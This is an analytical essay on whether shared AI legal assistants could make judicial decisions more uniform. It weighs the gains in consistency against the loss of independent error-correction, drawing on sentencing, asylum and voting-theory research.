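| Measure | Without JudgeGPT | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text that a detector classed as AI-written | 15.2% | +8.5 points |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 |
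| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 |
| Readability score | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Comparisons in which an AI grader preferred the judge's later opinion to an earlier one | 42% | +17 points |

These estimates come from at most 259 judges, so most are imprecise. Only the increase in AI-written text is significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant under a stricter test suited to such small samples (*p* = 0.16). The changes in length and readability could easily be due to chance.

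The quality result depends on GPT-5 mini, which compared opinions by the same judge for clarity, use of facts and legal reasoning. Models may give higher ratings to prose that resembles their own, as the reward models in *Argument Collapse* did. As a partial check, two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of 90 pairs. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). A separate check found no sign that JudgeGPT increased bias about gender or religion in the wording of opinions.

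The trial measured citation only by counting references to statutes and precedents. Mehmood and colleagues report no significant fall in that count, and neither group's estimate is significant on its own. But the estimates were negative for both groups with JudgeGPT, and a stricter test of the two together gives p = 0.037, so the tool may have led judges to cite less. The count doesn't show which authorities they dropped, so it can't show whether the remaining citations became more concentrated on a few cases.

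None of the trial's main outcomes compares one judge's opinions with another's, so it doesn't show whether judges with JudgeGPT came to cite the same cases, give the same reasons or reach the same results in similar disputes. The opinions and chat logs could help answer this. A researcher could score how similar each judge's opinions are to those of others in the same group, as Jo and Raghavan did with stories, and compare the change between groups. But the opinions concern different disputes, so the researcher would first have to match cases on similar issues.

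The usage figures limit how much convergence JudgeGPT could have caused directly. Trained judges made five requests and 26 decisions a week, so they could have consulted it on at most one case in five on average. Pakistan's trial judgments also bind few, if any, other courts. Much the same is true of judgments by the Irish High Court judges, who cited cases more often after students wrote Wikipedia articles about them.

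### Have published judgments become more alike?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether judges' opinions have become more alike, or their citations more concentrated, since AI assistants came into wide use in 2023. AI text does reach some judgments. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* reports that two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told a senator that staff members' use of AI had put false information into opinions they had released. A third of the federal judges in the Northwestern University survey let their staff use AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). But such errors are evidence of careless use, and they don't show whether many judges are settling on the same cases.

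*The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026), a post on a commercial training site, describes an analysis of more than 2,000 recent federal appeals decisions that found signs of AI drafting. Reynolds also says that opinions now vary less in style and that drafting tools rely on frequently cited secondary sources, such as textbooks and legal encyclopedias. The post doesn't name the study or give figures for either of these claims, so it is at best a lead to follow up.

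Even a reliable count of AI-drafted opinions wouldn't show that judges' opinions were converging. In the story experiment, 91% of chatbot users asked for at least one complete draft, yet the users who kept little of the chatbot's text wrote stories about as varied as people working alone did. The Decoder reported a count of AI text in complaints only, so it doesn't show how much AI text judgments contain.

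A real effect might also be too small to detect yet. In the earlier example, 40% of judges would cite a case without AI, and 90% of AI answers recommend it. If judges consult AI in a fifth of cases and half of those judges follow its answer, the share citing the case rises only to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% standard, a researcher would need about 1,500 decisions on the same question from before AI and another 1,500 from after, and few legal questions produce that many.

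## Is more uniform judging a gain?

If AI made judges decide more alike, many people who appear before them would have reason to welcome it. The Slaw columnist wants a body of law that reflects the reasoning of many minds, but when judges vary, two people in the same situation can get different results in the same courthouse because a clerk assigned them to different judges.

### The case for treating like cases alike

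*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, gives several reasons to want consistency. Similar cases deserve similar outcomes, predictable courts let people settle most disputes without a trial, and a person's liberty should depend on general standards rather than on which official decides. The study quotes Robert Jackson, who as attorney general told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the judge's personality. On this view, precedent exists partly to produce uniformity, so a tool that leads judges to follow it more closely may serve that purpose.

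*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between decision-makers faced with the same case, or in one person's decisions from morning to afternoon. The authors' best-known example, which also appears in the essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. According to UChicago News, the judges unanimously chose prison in only three of the 16 cases.

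Hypothetical cases hold the facts constant, but judges may take less care with them because nobody goes to prison. Real cases have real stakes but differ from one another, and research on asylum shows how much those differences matter.

### How much does the judge matter in asylum cases?

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues examined 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Courts generally assign these cases at random, so the researchers concluded that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk picks the judge. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal court data, reported a similar range in San Francisco, from 4.8% to 97.1%, in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025).

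In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much an applicant's outcome depends on which judge hears the case. The highest and lowest grant rates in a court are a poor guide to its typical judges. Some judges hear more of certain kinds of cases, and two judges who served in different years could not have drawn the same applicant. Grant rates also don't measure agreement, since two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every applicant or on none.

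To estimate how often judges would agree, Auerbach and Sobel took 92,218 applications from the 16 busiest courts, filed between 2007 and 2014 by people who had applied before the government took them to immigration court. For each application, they picked another judge who was sitting on the same day and used a statistical model to estimate how likely each judge was to grant asylum. Only one judge decided each case, so the data alone are consistent with any agreement rate from 63% to 88%. Auerbach and Sobel settle on 78%, which assumes that evidence missing from their data, such as how convincing the applicant was, leads judges to agree as much as the recorded facts do.

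That assumption is reasonable, but another of the study's choices makes the judges look more alike. Only about 40% of the applications ended in a grant or a denial. The study counts the rest, including withdrawn and abandoned applications, as "not granted", so two judges can agree without either having ruled on the merits. Even at 78% agreement, more than one applicant in five would have received a different result from the other judge. That is a large risk for someone who fears persecution at home, even if "roulette" overstates the role of chance in most courts.

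### What the Sentencing Guidelines standardized

The United States has already tried to make judges more uniform on a large scale. Before the late 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to a high maximum. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* describes a 1974 experiment in which judges sentenced offenders based on 20 real cases. In one case, the harshest sentence was more than 17 years longer than the lightest. Judges also differed in which crimes they punished most severely. Some were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.

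Congress responded in 1984 by creating the Commission, which wrote the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. A judge scored the offense using facts such as the quantity of drugs or the presence of a gun, combined the score with the offender's criminal record, and looked up a range of months. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World*, a judge could leave that range only for a circumstance that the Commission hadn't adequately considered. Researchers could explain 30 to 40% of the variation in federal sentences from the recorded facts before the Guidelines, and more than 80% under them.

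Differences between judges' sentences shrank modestly. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites research in 25 cities that found the expected gap between two judges with similar cases fell from 4.9 months, or 17% of the average sentence, in 1986–87 to 3.9 months, or 11%, in 1988–93. These figures imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35 as judges became more alike.

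In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory. Two 2007 decisions, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, loosened them further by limiting appeals courts' review and letting judges depart from the range if they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

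Yang measured the effect using data on more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009. She compared an average judge with one who was one standard deviation harsher, or harsher than roughly five in six colleagues. Being assigned the harsher judge added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. In a 2019 Sentencing Commission study, the spread between judges also grew in 23 of the 30 cities covered. These figures measure only judges' average severity, so they miss much of the variation found in the 1974 experiment, such as a judge being lenient on drugs but harsh on fraud.

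### Did the Guidelines fix bad norms in place?

Binding rules spread whatever judgment their authors put into them. Baron-Evans and Stith, in *Booker Rules* (2012), object that the Guidelines were unexplained and imbalanced and eradicated reasoned departures. Crack cocaine is the clearest example, since the Guidelines treated one gram of it as seriously as 100 grams of powder. The Commission tried to abandon that ratio in 1995, but Congress blocked the change and didn't reduce it until 2010. In the meantime, *Kimbrough* let individual judges reject the ratio.

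Judges' habits also outlasted the binding rules. In the 2014 version of her study, Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less anchored to the Guidelines than those who had sentenced when the Guidelines were binding. This would be expected if judges absorb a standard by working with it, and an AI assistant could have a similar lasting effect even if its advice were never binding. Still, in a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of judges said the advisory Guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, while 3% favored the old mandatory system.

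The binding Guidelines also moved some discretion to prosecutors. Lawyers began to bargain over the facts that determined the sentencing range, such as drug weight, and even over the date of the offense, which could bring the case under a more lenient edition of the Guidelines. In a mid-1990s survey, 43% of probation districts reported that the calculations in plea agreements were based on accurate and complete facts in at most half of cases. Yang found signs that prosecutors considered which judge had the case when deciding whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence. If judges all relied on one AI tool, lawyers would have a similar incentive to learn which facts and phrases influence its output.

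### Bias, noise and the error of a uniform tool

Whether uniformity helps depends on what judges become uniform around. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish bias, the average of the errors, from noise, the variability of the errors. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This works because each error is the average error, or bias, plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared, and twice the product of the bias and the deviation. The deviations average zero, so the last term does too.

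Suppose the right sentence for an offense is 36 months, and five judges would give 30, 38, 42, 46 and 54 months. Their average is 42, so their bias is 6 months. The noise is 8 months, and the mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. A tool that gives everyone the same sentence has no noise, so its mean squared error is lower than the judges' if its bias is below 10 months. The table compares the judges with two such tools, and with the same judges after each moves halfway from their own sentence towards the tool's.

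| Who decides | Bias (months) | Noise (months) | Mean squared error | Average size of error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five judges | 6 | 8 | 100 | 8.4 |
| A tool that always gives 45 months | 9 | 0 | 81 | 9.0 |
| A tool that always gives 48 months | 12 | 0 | 144 | 12.0 |
| Judges who move halfway to 45 | 7.5 | 4 | 72 | 7.5 |
| Judges who move halfway to 48 | 9 | 4 | 97 | 9.0 |

The 45-month tool is more biased than the judges but has a lower mean squared error. Judges who move halfway towards it do better than either the judges or the tool alone. Even the 48-month tool, which is much worse than the judges on its own, slightly lowers their squared error if they move only halfway towards it.

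But squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total. Someone who thinks each extra month in prison is equally bad would look at the last column, where the 45-month tool does slightly worse than the judges. The tool also keeps the five defendants in prison for a total of 45 months more than they deserve, compared with 30 under the judges. The squared measure suits people who care most about preventing extreme injustice, such as the 54-month sentence one defendant gets. The choice between the two measures is a moral one.

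The calculation also assumes that we know the right sentence. Researchers can measure noise without knowing it, by giving several judges the same case, but they can't measure bias that way. Auerbach and Sobel note that comparing officials with their peers won't reveal a fault that all of them share. So a court could show that an AI tool had made its judges' sentences more uniform long before it could show that they were more accurate.

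Adding people doesn't remove a shared bias either. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The group's random error shrinks to 29% of one member's, so the group looks reliable but stays almost as biased as one person.

Recent asylum decisions show how agreement can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases that fiscal year, only 43% had been serving before President Trump took office, and many of those who stayed also denied more. If two judges each granted 5.5% of cases at random, they would agree 0.945² + 0.055² = 90% of the time, more often than the judges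 Auerbach and Sobel studied, even though luck alone would determine which applicants won. The denial rate alone can't show whether these decisions are wrong, since the mix of cases and the policies that judges must apply also changed.

Bias and noise can also change separately. Judges' sentences diverged after *Booker*, but it's disputed whether the gap between Black and white defendants widened. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found larger racial differences. A literature review by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes research that found no convincing evidence that *Booker* caused the gap to grow, and another study that attributes a later increase mainly to mandatory minimum sentences. A rule that binds every judge equally can still affect one group more harshly.

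### Would AI bring consistency, and would people accept it?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, argues that government agencies could use algorithms to reduce both kinds of error. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he notes that algorithms don't use people's mental shortcuts, but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if their data or the outcome they predict reflects it. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) summarizes his test as weighing costs against benefits, with algorithms most useful where people are likely to make mistakes and the software isn't.

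In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), University of Toronto law professor Benjamin Alarie and Abdi Aidid argue that better data and prediction will eventually make the law functionally complete, so that people can learn in advance how it applies to almost any situation. That would greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer. But a system that predicts answers from past decisions has the least evidence where no court has ruled, and if courts adopted its predictions there, they would extend old patterns to new questions.

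The consistency Sunstein describes comes from software that returns the same score for the same inputs. Language models don't always do that. GPT-4o, for example, changed its answers in the war crimes case. GPT-5 was far steadier in the car accident case, where federal judges reached the expected result only 52% of the time. But that case had a fairly clear answer, and judges won't all use the same product or word their prompts the same way. A published table of ranges would make outcomes more uniform than a chatbot would.

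People may also reject consistent decisions. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, collect surveys and experiments from 2023 to 2025 and find that people accept AI much more readily for technical legal work than for decisions that involve values. In the surveys they cite, 70% of the public favored giving AI a supporting role, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions. In an experiment with 1,800 participants, people preferred judges who relied on their own expertise.

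These results show distrust of AI more clearly than distrust of consistency. None of the studies compared a consistent AI with an inconsistent one, or had people choose between a predictable machine and a judge whose sentences vary by years. Zhang and Xu also cite a 35% figure for trust in judicial decision-making, but their table describes it as trust in the judicial system, so it is weak evidence about AI. Public distrust still matters, because courts depend on losing parties accepting the result.

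### Can outcomes agree while reasons differ?

Lasting uniformity in outcomes requires judges to agree on the rule, which weakens one possible defense of AI assistance, that courts can have uniform outcomes and keep their variety of reasons. In the marina dispute, all ten judges ordered the marina to pay, but for three different reasons. Suppose the next marina writes a clause that mentions carelessness, and the boat owner signs next to it before paying. The four judges who required the clause to mention carelessness now rule for the marina, and so do the three who had relied on the owner never seeing it. The three who found the clause unfair to consumers still rule for the owner, so the judges split seven to three.

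Sentencing looks more promising, because the outcome is a number and a trial judge's sentence doesn't bind other courts. Two judges could both choose 40 months, one to deter others and the other because the offender deserves it. In practice, though, judges' goals affect the sentences they choose. The Commission describes a study of 264 federal judges in which those who emphasized deterrence and keeping offenders off the streets gave sentences at least ten months longer on average than those with other goals. If a rule made both groups impose the same sentence, their reasons would have little effect on it.

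*Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006) reports that judges had a legal duty to avoid unwarranted disparities, but the binding Guidelines gave them little reason to work out what that duty meant. When *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory, judges could again act on their own reasons, and the differences between their sentences grew. Advisory ranges are therefore a compromise that keeps some of the uniformity and lets judges disagree with the standard, as *Kimbrough* allowed them to do with crack cocaine.

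An AI assistant would make it harder to separate outcomes from reasons, because it usually supplies both in one answer. If judges took only the outcome and wrote their own explanations, the published opinions would look varied. But the judges would be finding reasons for results that came from the tool, and a litigant reading an opinion couldn't tell whether those reasons had decided the case.

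## How do courts correct errors, and what does a shared assistant do to that?

Judges make mistakes with or without AI, and court systems depend on other people to find them, including opposing lawyers, fellow judges, appeals courts and courts in other regions. But people rarely catch a mistake they are making themselves, so an assistant that misleads a judge does more lasting harm if it also misleads those who check the judge's work.

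### Who catches a judge's mistake?

The opposing lawyer gets the first chance to catch an error. Suppose that, in a dispute between a marina and a boat owner, the marina's lawyer cites an old shipping case and leaves out a later decision that narrowed it. The boat owner's lawyer has good reason to find the later decision and show it to the judge. This check works only if the two lawyers' searches can turn up different cases. If both lawyers ask the same assistant, both briefs may omit the later decision.

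In the US federal courts, the loser can appeal, usually to a panel of three judges. A panel catches more mistakes than a single judge only if its members form their own views. In *The Votes of Other Judges* (2016), Posner and Vermeule contrast judges who vote as if each were alone on the court with judges who also treat their colleagues' votes as information. A judge who learns from colleagues may vote more accurately, but an outsider learns less from that vote because it partly repeats theirs. A judge who still disagrees can publish a dissent, which gives later courts a detailed argument against the ruling.

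Some proposed reforms rely on disagreement even more. *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* suggests that one appeals judge should review most decisions, with a second joining only if the first wants to reverse. If every judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently, this system reaches the right result 78% of the time. That matches the accuracy of three appeals judges voting, but uses only 1.4 appeals judges on average. If the trial judge and the first appeals judge follow the same assistant, however, they never disagree, so the second is never called in.

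An appeals court's mistakes can last for years. Under the "law of the circuit" doctrine, a panel's first published decision on a question binds later panels of the same court. Normally, only the full appeals court, the Supreme Court or a change in the law can displace it. Courts in other regions don't have to follow it, and when one decides the question differently, the result is a circuit split.

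The main signal that reaches the Supreme Court is a split, which arises only when at least one appeals court answers a legal question differently from the others. *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a report by Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, finds that around 70% of the Court's docket involves apparent conflicts. The Court heard only 73 arguments in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in fiscal 2025. The report also lists 97 decisions from 2025 that acknowledged a split and were still in place the following July.

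Courts correct mistakes that have already become precedent by overruling them. This requires a litigant who will pay to argue against a settled rule and judges who doubt the rule. An assistant that tells the litigant the rule is settled is accurate about current law, but it also gives the litigant a reason not to challenge the rule.

### What independence adds to a vote

Suppose nine judges face questions with two possible answers. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five judges are, so its accuracy is

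the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>9 − *k*</sup>, for *k* from 5 to 9,

which is 90.1%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to.

If all nine judges always follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, which greatly helps anyone whose case is decided by a single judge. But the accuracy of the nine-judge majority goes from 90.1% to 90%, because the majority is now right exactly as often as the assistant. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, each judge still improves, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. If the judges each became 90% accurate while still making independent mistakes, their majority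 would be right 99.9% of the time.

The table shows what happens if only some of the nine judges always follow the 90% assistant while the others decide alone.

| Judges who follow the assistant | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 92.8% |
| 2 | 93.9% |
| 3 | 93.2% |
| 4 | 91.5% |
| 5 or more | 90.0% |

The assistant helps most when only a minority of judges follow it and the rest think for themselves. Once five of the nine judges follow it, the other four can't change any result.

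Lower courts have more to gain, because fewer judges look at each case. Suppose every loser appeals to a panel of three judges who each reach the right answer 70% of the time. The panel corrects 78% of the trial judge's mistakes, and 22% of cases still end wrongly. If the trial judge and the panel all follow the assistant, which is right 90% of the time, 10% of cases end wrongly and the appeal corrects none of them. Litigants as a group do better, but those whose cases the assistant gets wrong lose any real chance of winning on appeal.

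All these figures overstate how well judges do without AI, because judges' mistakes aren't independent. Judges attend similar law schools, read the same briefs and know one another's opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, say that voters "notoriously" violate the theorem's independence assumption, and that its conclusion that large crowds are infallible is misleading. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking* adds that the theorem suits courts least where judges deliberate together, as on an appeals panel. The losses from a shared assistant are therefore smaller than the arithmetic suggests, by an amount that depends on how correlated judges' mistakes already are.

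### How many judges is a group worth?

The formula that makes three forecasting models worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters applies to judges too. Suppose that judges estimate a quantity, such as a fair sentence, and that each judge's error has variance *s*². If the errors are independent, the average of *N* estimates has an error variance of *s*²/*N*. If the errors of every pair of judges correlate at *r*, the variance is *s*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*. The effective number is how many independent judges would produce an average with that same variance:

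*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when *r* is 0, as five when it is 0.1, as 2.6 when it is 0.3, and as one when it is 1. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.3, a thousand judges count as about 3.3. For yes-or-no votes, the formula is only a rough guide.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of independent forecasters among copies of one AI model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small 2024 model, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's favored answer was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy achieved alone. Markets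 of 5 to 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%.

Each copy could see the market price before it bet, but this probably explains little of the correlation, because copies that answered separately, without a market, had errors almost as correlated (0.68 on average across four models). Errors of different companies' models correlated at 0.40, which would make ten models worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

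Begin and colleagues also compared models before and after preference tuning. In a 70-billion-parameter model, tuning raised accuracy from 68% to 78% and the correlation between errors made by different copies from 0.47 to 0.75. A court system that chose the tuned version would give each judge a better assistant, but each additional user would contribute less independent information.

Two features of the test probably raise the correlations. Its questions are about popular misconceptions, which models may all have absorbed from the same text. Some questions are also harder than others, which raised measured agreement on the model leaderboards too.

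A supplier could try to build several assistants that fail on different questions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far this can work when all the models learn from one body of data. If a model trained on one sample gets a certain kind of case wrong 20% of the time, two models trained on separate samples of the same size will both get it wrong only 4% of the time. Retraining on the same sample with different random choices can also help if the errors come from those choices.

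But if the shared data contains no example of a rare kind of case, every model trained on it may fail on that case, however many there are. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help. In law, for example, there might be no published decision involving a boat owner who lives on the boat. A second assistant trained on the same decisions would then be unlikely to treat living aboard as relevant.

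### When a better algorithm makes the group worse

So far, the worst that a 90% assistant has done to the group is to leave it no better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a more accurate shared algorithm can leave a group worse off even though each member is right to adopt it. Their example is hiring:

1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which neither firm knows.
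2. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The two evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.
3. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.
4. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, the evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

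| This firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| The algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm gains by switching to the algorithm. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with 6.17 instead of 6.21.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is a "preference for the first position": when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second choice. A firm that chooses after its rival therefore does better with an independent ranking than with the same one, because its first choice is often still available. The second is a "preference for weaker competition": a firm that chooses second gets a better candidate if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

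The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and improves it until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator does better against a rival with a human evaluator than against one with the algorithm. Both firms would therefore do better if both went back to their evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, neither firm wants to go back alone, but both would still gain by going back together.

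The loss depends on the algorithm being only slightly better. In the example above, raising its factor from 2.15 to 2.25 makes shared use better than two human evaluators. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also modest, about 4% of total welfare in one case with three candidates and about 0.2% in one with three firms. In one common ranking model, sharing does no harm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each choose their own best option achieve at least half of the highest possible welfare, for any number of firms and sources of advice. This holds if no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the ordering condition, the loss has no limit. An assistant with a built-in lean, such as the tendency towards prosecution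 in ChatGPT's memos, could break that condition for some kinds of case.

The model fits courts only loosely, because two courts can adopt the same rule but two firms can't hire the same person. The closest equivalent is a supreme court that chooses among rules developed by lower courts. A second lower court that repeats the first one's answer adds nothing to that choice, but one that reasons separately may find a better rule that the first court ranked low.

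### Why wait for courts to disagree?

American judges and scholars have long disagreed about percolation, which means letting several lower courts decide a question before the Supreme Court does. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought this could produce "a better informed and more enduring" ruling. More recently, Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have objected to nationwide injunctions, which let one trial judge block a government policy across the country, partly because these injunctions cut percolation short.

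Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, sort the information that percolation might give the Court into five kinds:

- arguments and possible rules that the justices might not have thought of
- a range of facts, so that one unusual case doesn't shape the rule for everyone
- evidence of how different rules work in practice
- a preview of how the public and other lawyers will react
- signals from the results themselves, such as a conservative judge ruling for the side that conservatives usually oppose

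Waiting also causes harm. People in the same situation get different treatment, businesses don't know which rule to follow, and parties pay to argue the same question repeatedly. Justice William Rehnquist wrote in 1986 that it is little comfort to someone who lost years ago to learn that the case was part of a percolation process. In a 1983 death penalty case, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the state could execute prisoners before the Supreme Court decided whether it had violated their rights.

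Coenen and Davis are skeptical of waiting. They argue that most of the information would reach the justices anyway, because outside groups file briefs in 98% of Supreme Court cases, about 800 briefs a term, and scholars and bloggers add their own analyses. They think percolation is most useful on questions where judges have special experience, such as court procedure. As a quicker substitute, the Court could ask lower courts for their views while a case is pending.

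If they are right, the Supreme Court would lose little if an assistant led lower courts to agree, and many litigants would be spared unequal treatment. But their argument depends on the substitutes staying varied. They acknowledge that important ideas could be missed if all contributors shared the same outlook, and they rely on opposing lawyers to prevent that. If the people who write the briefs and commentary consult the same assistant as the lower courts, the substitutes may become less varied along with the opinions.

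Patent law gives some idea of a system without circuit splits, because one court, the Federal Circuit, hears practically every patent appeal. Narechania finds in *Certiorari, Universality, and a Patent Puzzle* that the Supreme Court looks instead for conflicts between patent law and other fields of law. So the justices can use other signs that a case needs review when there are no splits. Coenen and Davis also cite scholars who think that patent law has ossified and that interest groups have captured it. But the Federal Circuit is also a specialist court, so any problems may come from its specialization rather than from the lack of competing decisions.

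Clark and Kastellec (2013), in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, mathematically model when the Supreme Court should settle a question that lower courts are still deciding. In the model, the Court learns from each new ruling, but it incurs a penalty for every round it leaves the question open, a further penalty while lower courts conflict, and another if it finally picks the wrong rule. The model implies that the Court should often let an early conflict continue, because it still has much to learn, but should usually step in at once if the first disagreement comes after many courts have agreed.

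In the model, the Supreme Court also gains little by waiting if lower courts are very accurate, because one or two rulings are then enough, or if they are so unreliable that the Court learns almost nothing from their rulings. A good assistant would make lower courts more accurate and so give the Court less reason to wait. But Clark and Kastellec assume that lower courts judge independently, and courts that share an assistant don't.

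### What ten courts out of twelve prove

The Supreme Court treats agreement among lower courts as evidence. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), a case about the federal Speedy Trial Act, every other appeals court to consider the question had rejected the reading under review. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that this unanimity deserved "strong consideration". How much weight such agreement deserves depends on how the courts reached their answers.

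Suppose ten of the twelve regional appeals courts choose rule A and two choose rule B. Each court is right 70% of the time when it reasons for itself, and the Supreme Court starts with no preference. Clark and Kastellec use Bayes' rule to model learning from rulings. Under that rule, each court that chooses A multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each court that chooses B divides them by 2.33. After twelve independent rulings, the odds in favor of A are 2.33<sup>10 − 2</sup>, or about 880 to 1.

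If the ten courts all followed one assistant, their rulings count as one piece of evidence. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, that evidence alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of their answer. Two other courts reasoned for themselves and chose B, and dividing by 2.33 for each of them leaves odds of 1.65 to 1. If the assistant is only as accurate as one court, the odds fall to 3 to 7, and the two courts that chose B are probably right.

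| How the courts decided | Chance that the ten are right |
|---|---|
| All twelve reasoned separately | 99.9% |
| Ten followed an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and two reasoned separately | 62% |
| Ten followed an assistant that is right 70% of the time, and two reasoned separately | 30% |
| Each court had an 80% chance of following the 90% assistant, and nobody knows which did | 80% |

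The last row is the most realistic, since judges seldom disclose how they used AI. In that row, agreement among ten of twelve courts is weaker evidence than the assistant's answer alone, which would be right 90% of the time, however overwhelming the majority looks. The two dissents weaken the evidence because courts are more likely to disagree with the assistant when it is wrong.

A few courts reasoning independently are often enough to reveal an assistant's error. If the assistant is wrong and each of the twelve courts has an 80% chance of following it, each has a 14% chance of reasoning separately and getting the answer right, and there is an 84% chance that at least one will. If each court has a 95% chance of following the assistant, that chance falls to 35%. It also falls when fewer courts consider the question. In the conflicts that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995, it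 had an average of 4.5 appeals court rulings to compare. With five courts and an 80% chance of following, the chance that at least one independently gets the answer right is only 53%.

### Courts already follow one another

Courts' rulings can depend on one another even without AI. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that each have some private information about how the Supreme Court would read the law and can also see what other appeals courts have decided. In the model, later courts rely increasingly on earlier rulings and less on their own information, which economists call herding.

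In a simple version, twelve courts decide the same question in turn, choosing A or B. Each court's own analysis is right 70% of the time, each knows the others are equally good, and a court that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own analysis. The first two courts choose A. The third court's analysis favors B, but that is one piece of evidence against two, so it sensibly chooses A as well. It would have chosen A whatever its own analysis favored, so its decision gives the fourth court no new evidence. The fourth court and every later court are therefore in the same position as the third, and all twelve choose A. Only the first two decisions added information, so the odds that A is right are 2.33², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. If twelve independent courts had agreed, the odds would be about 26,000 to 1.

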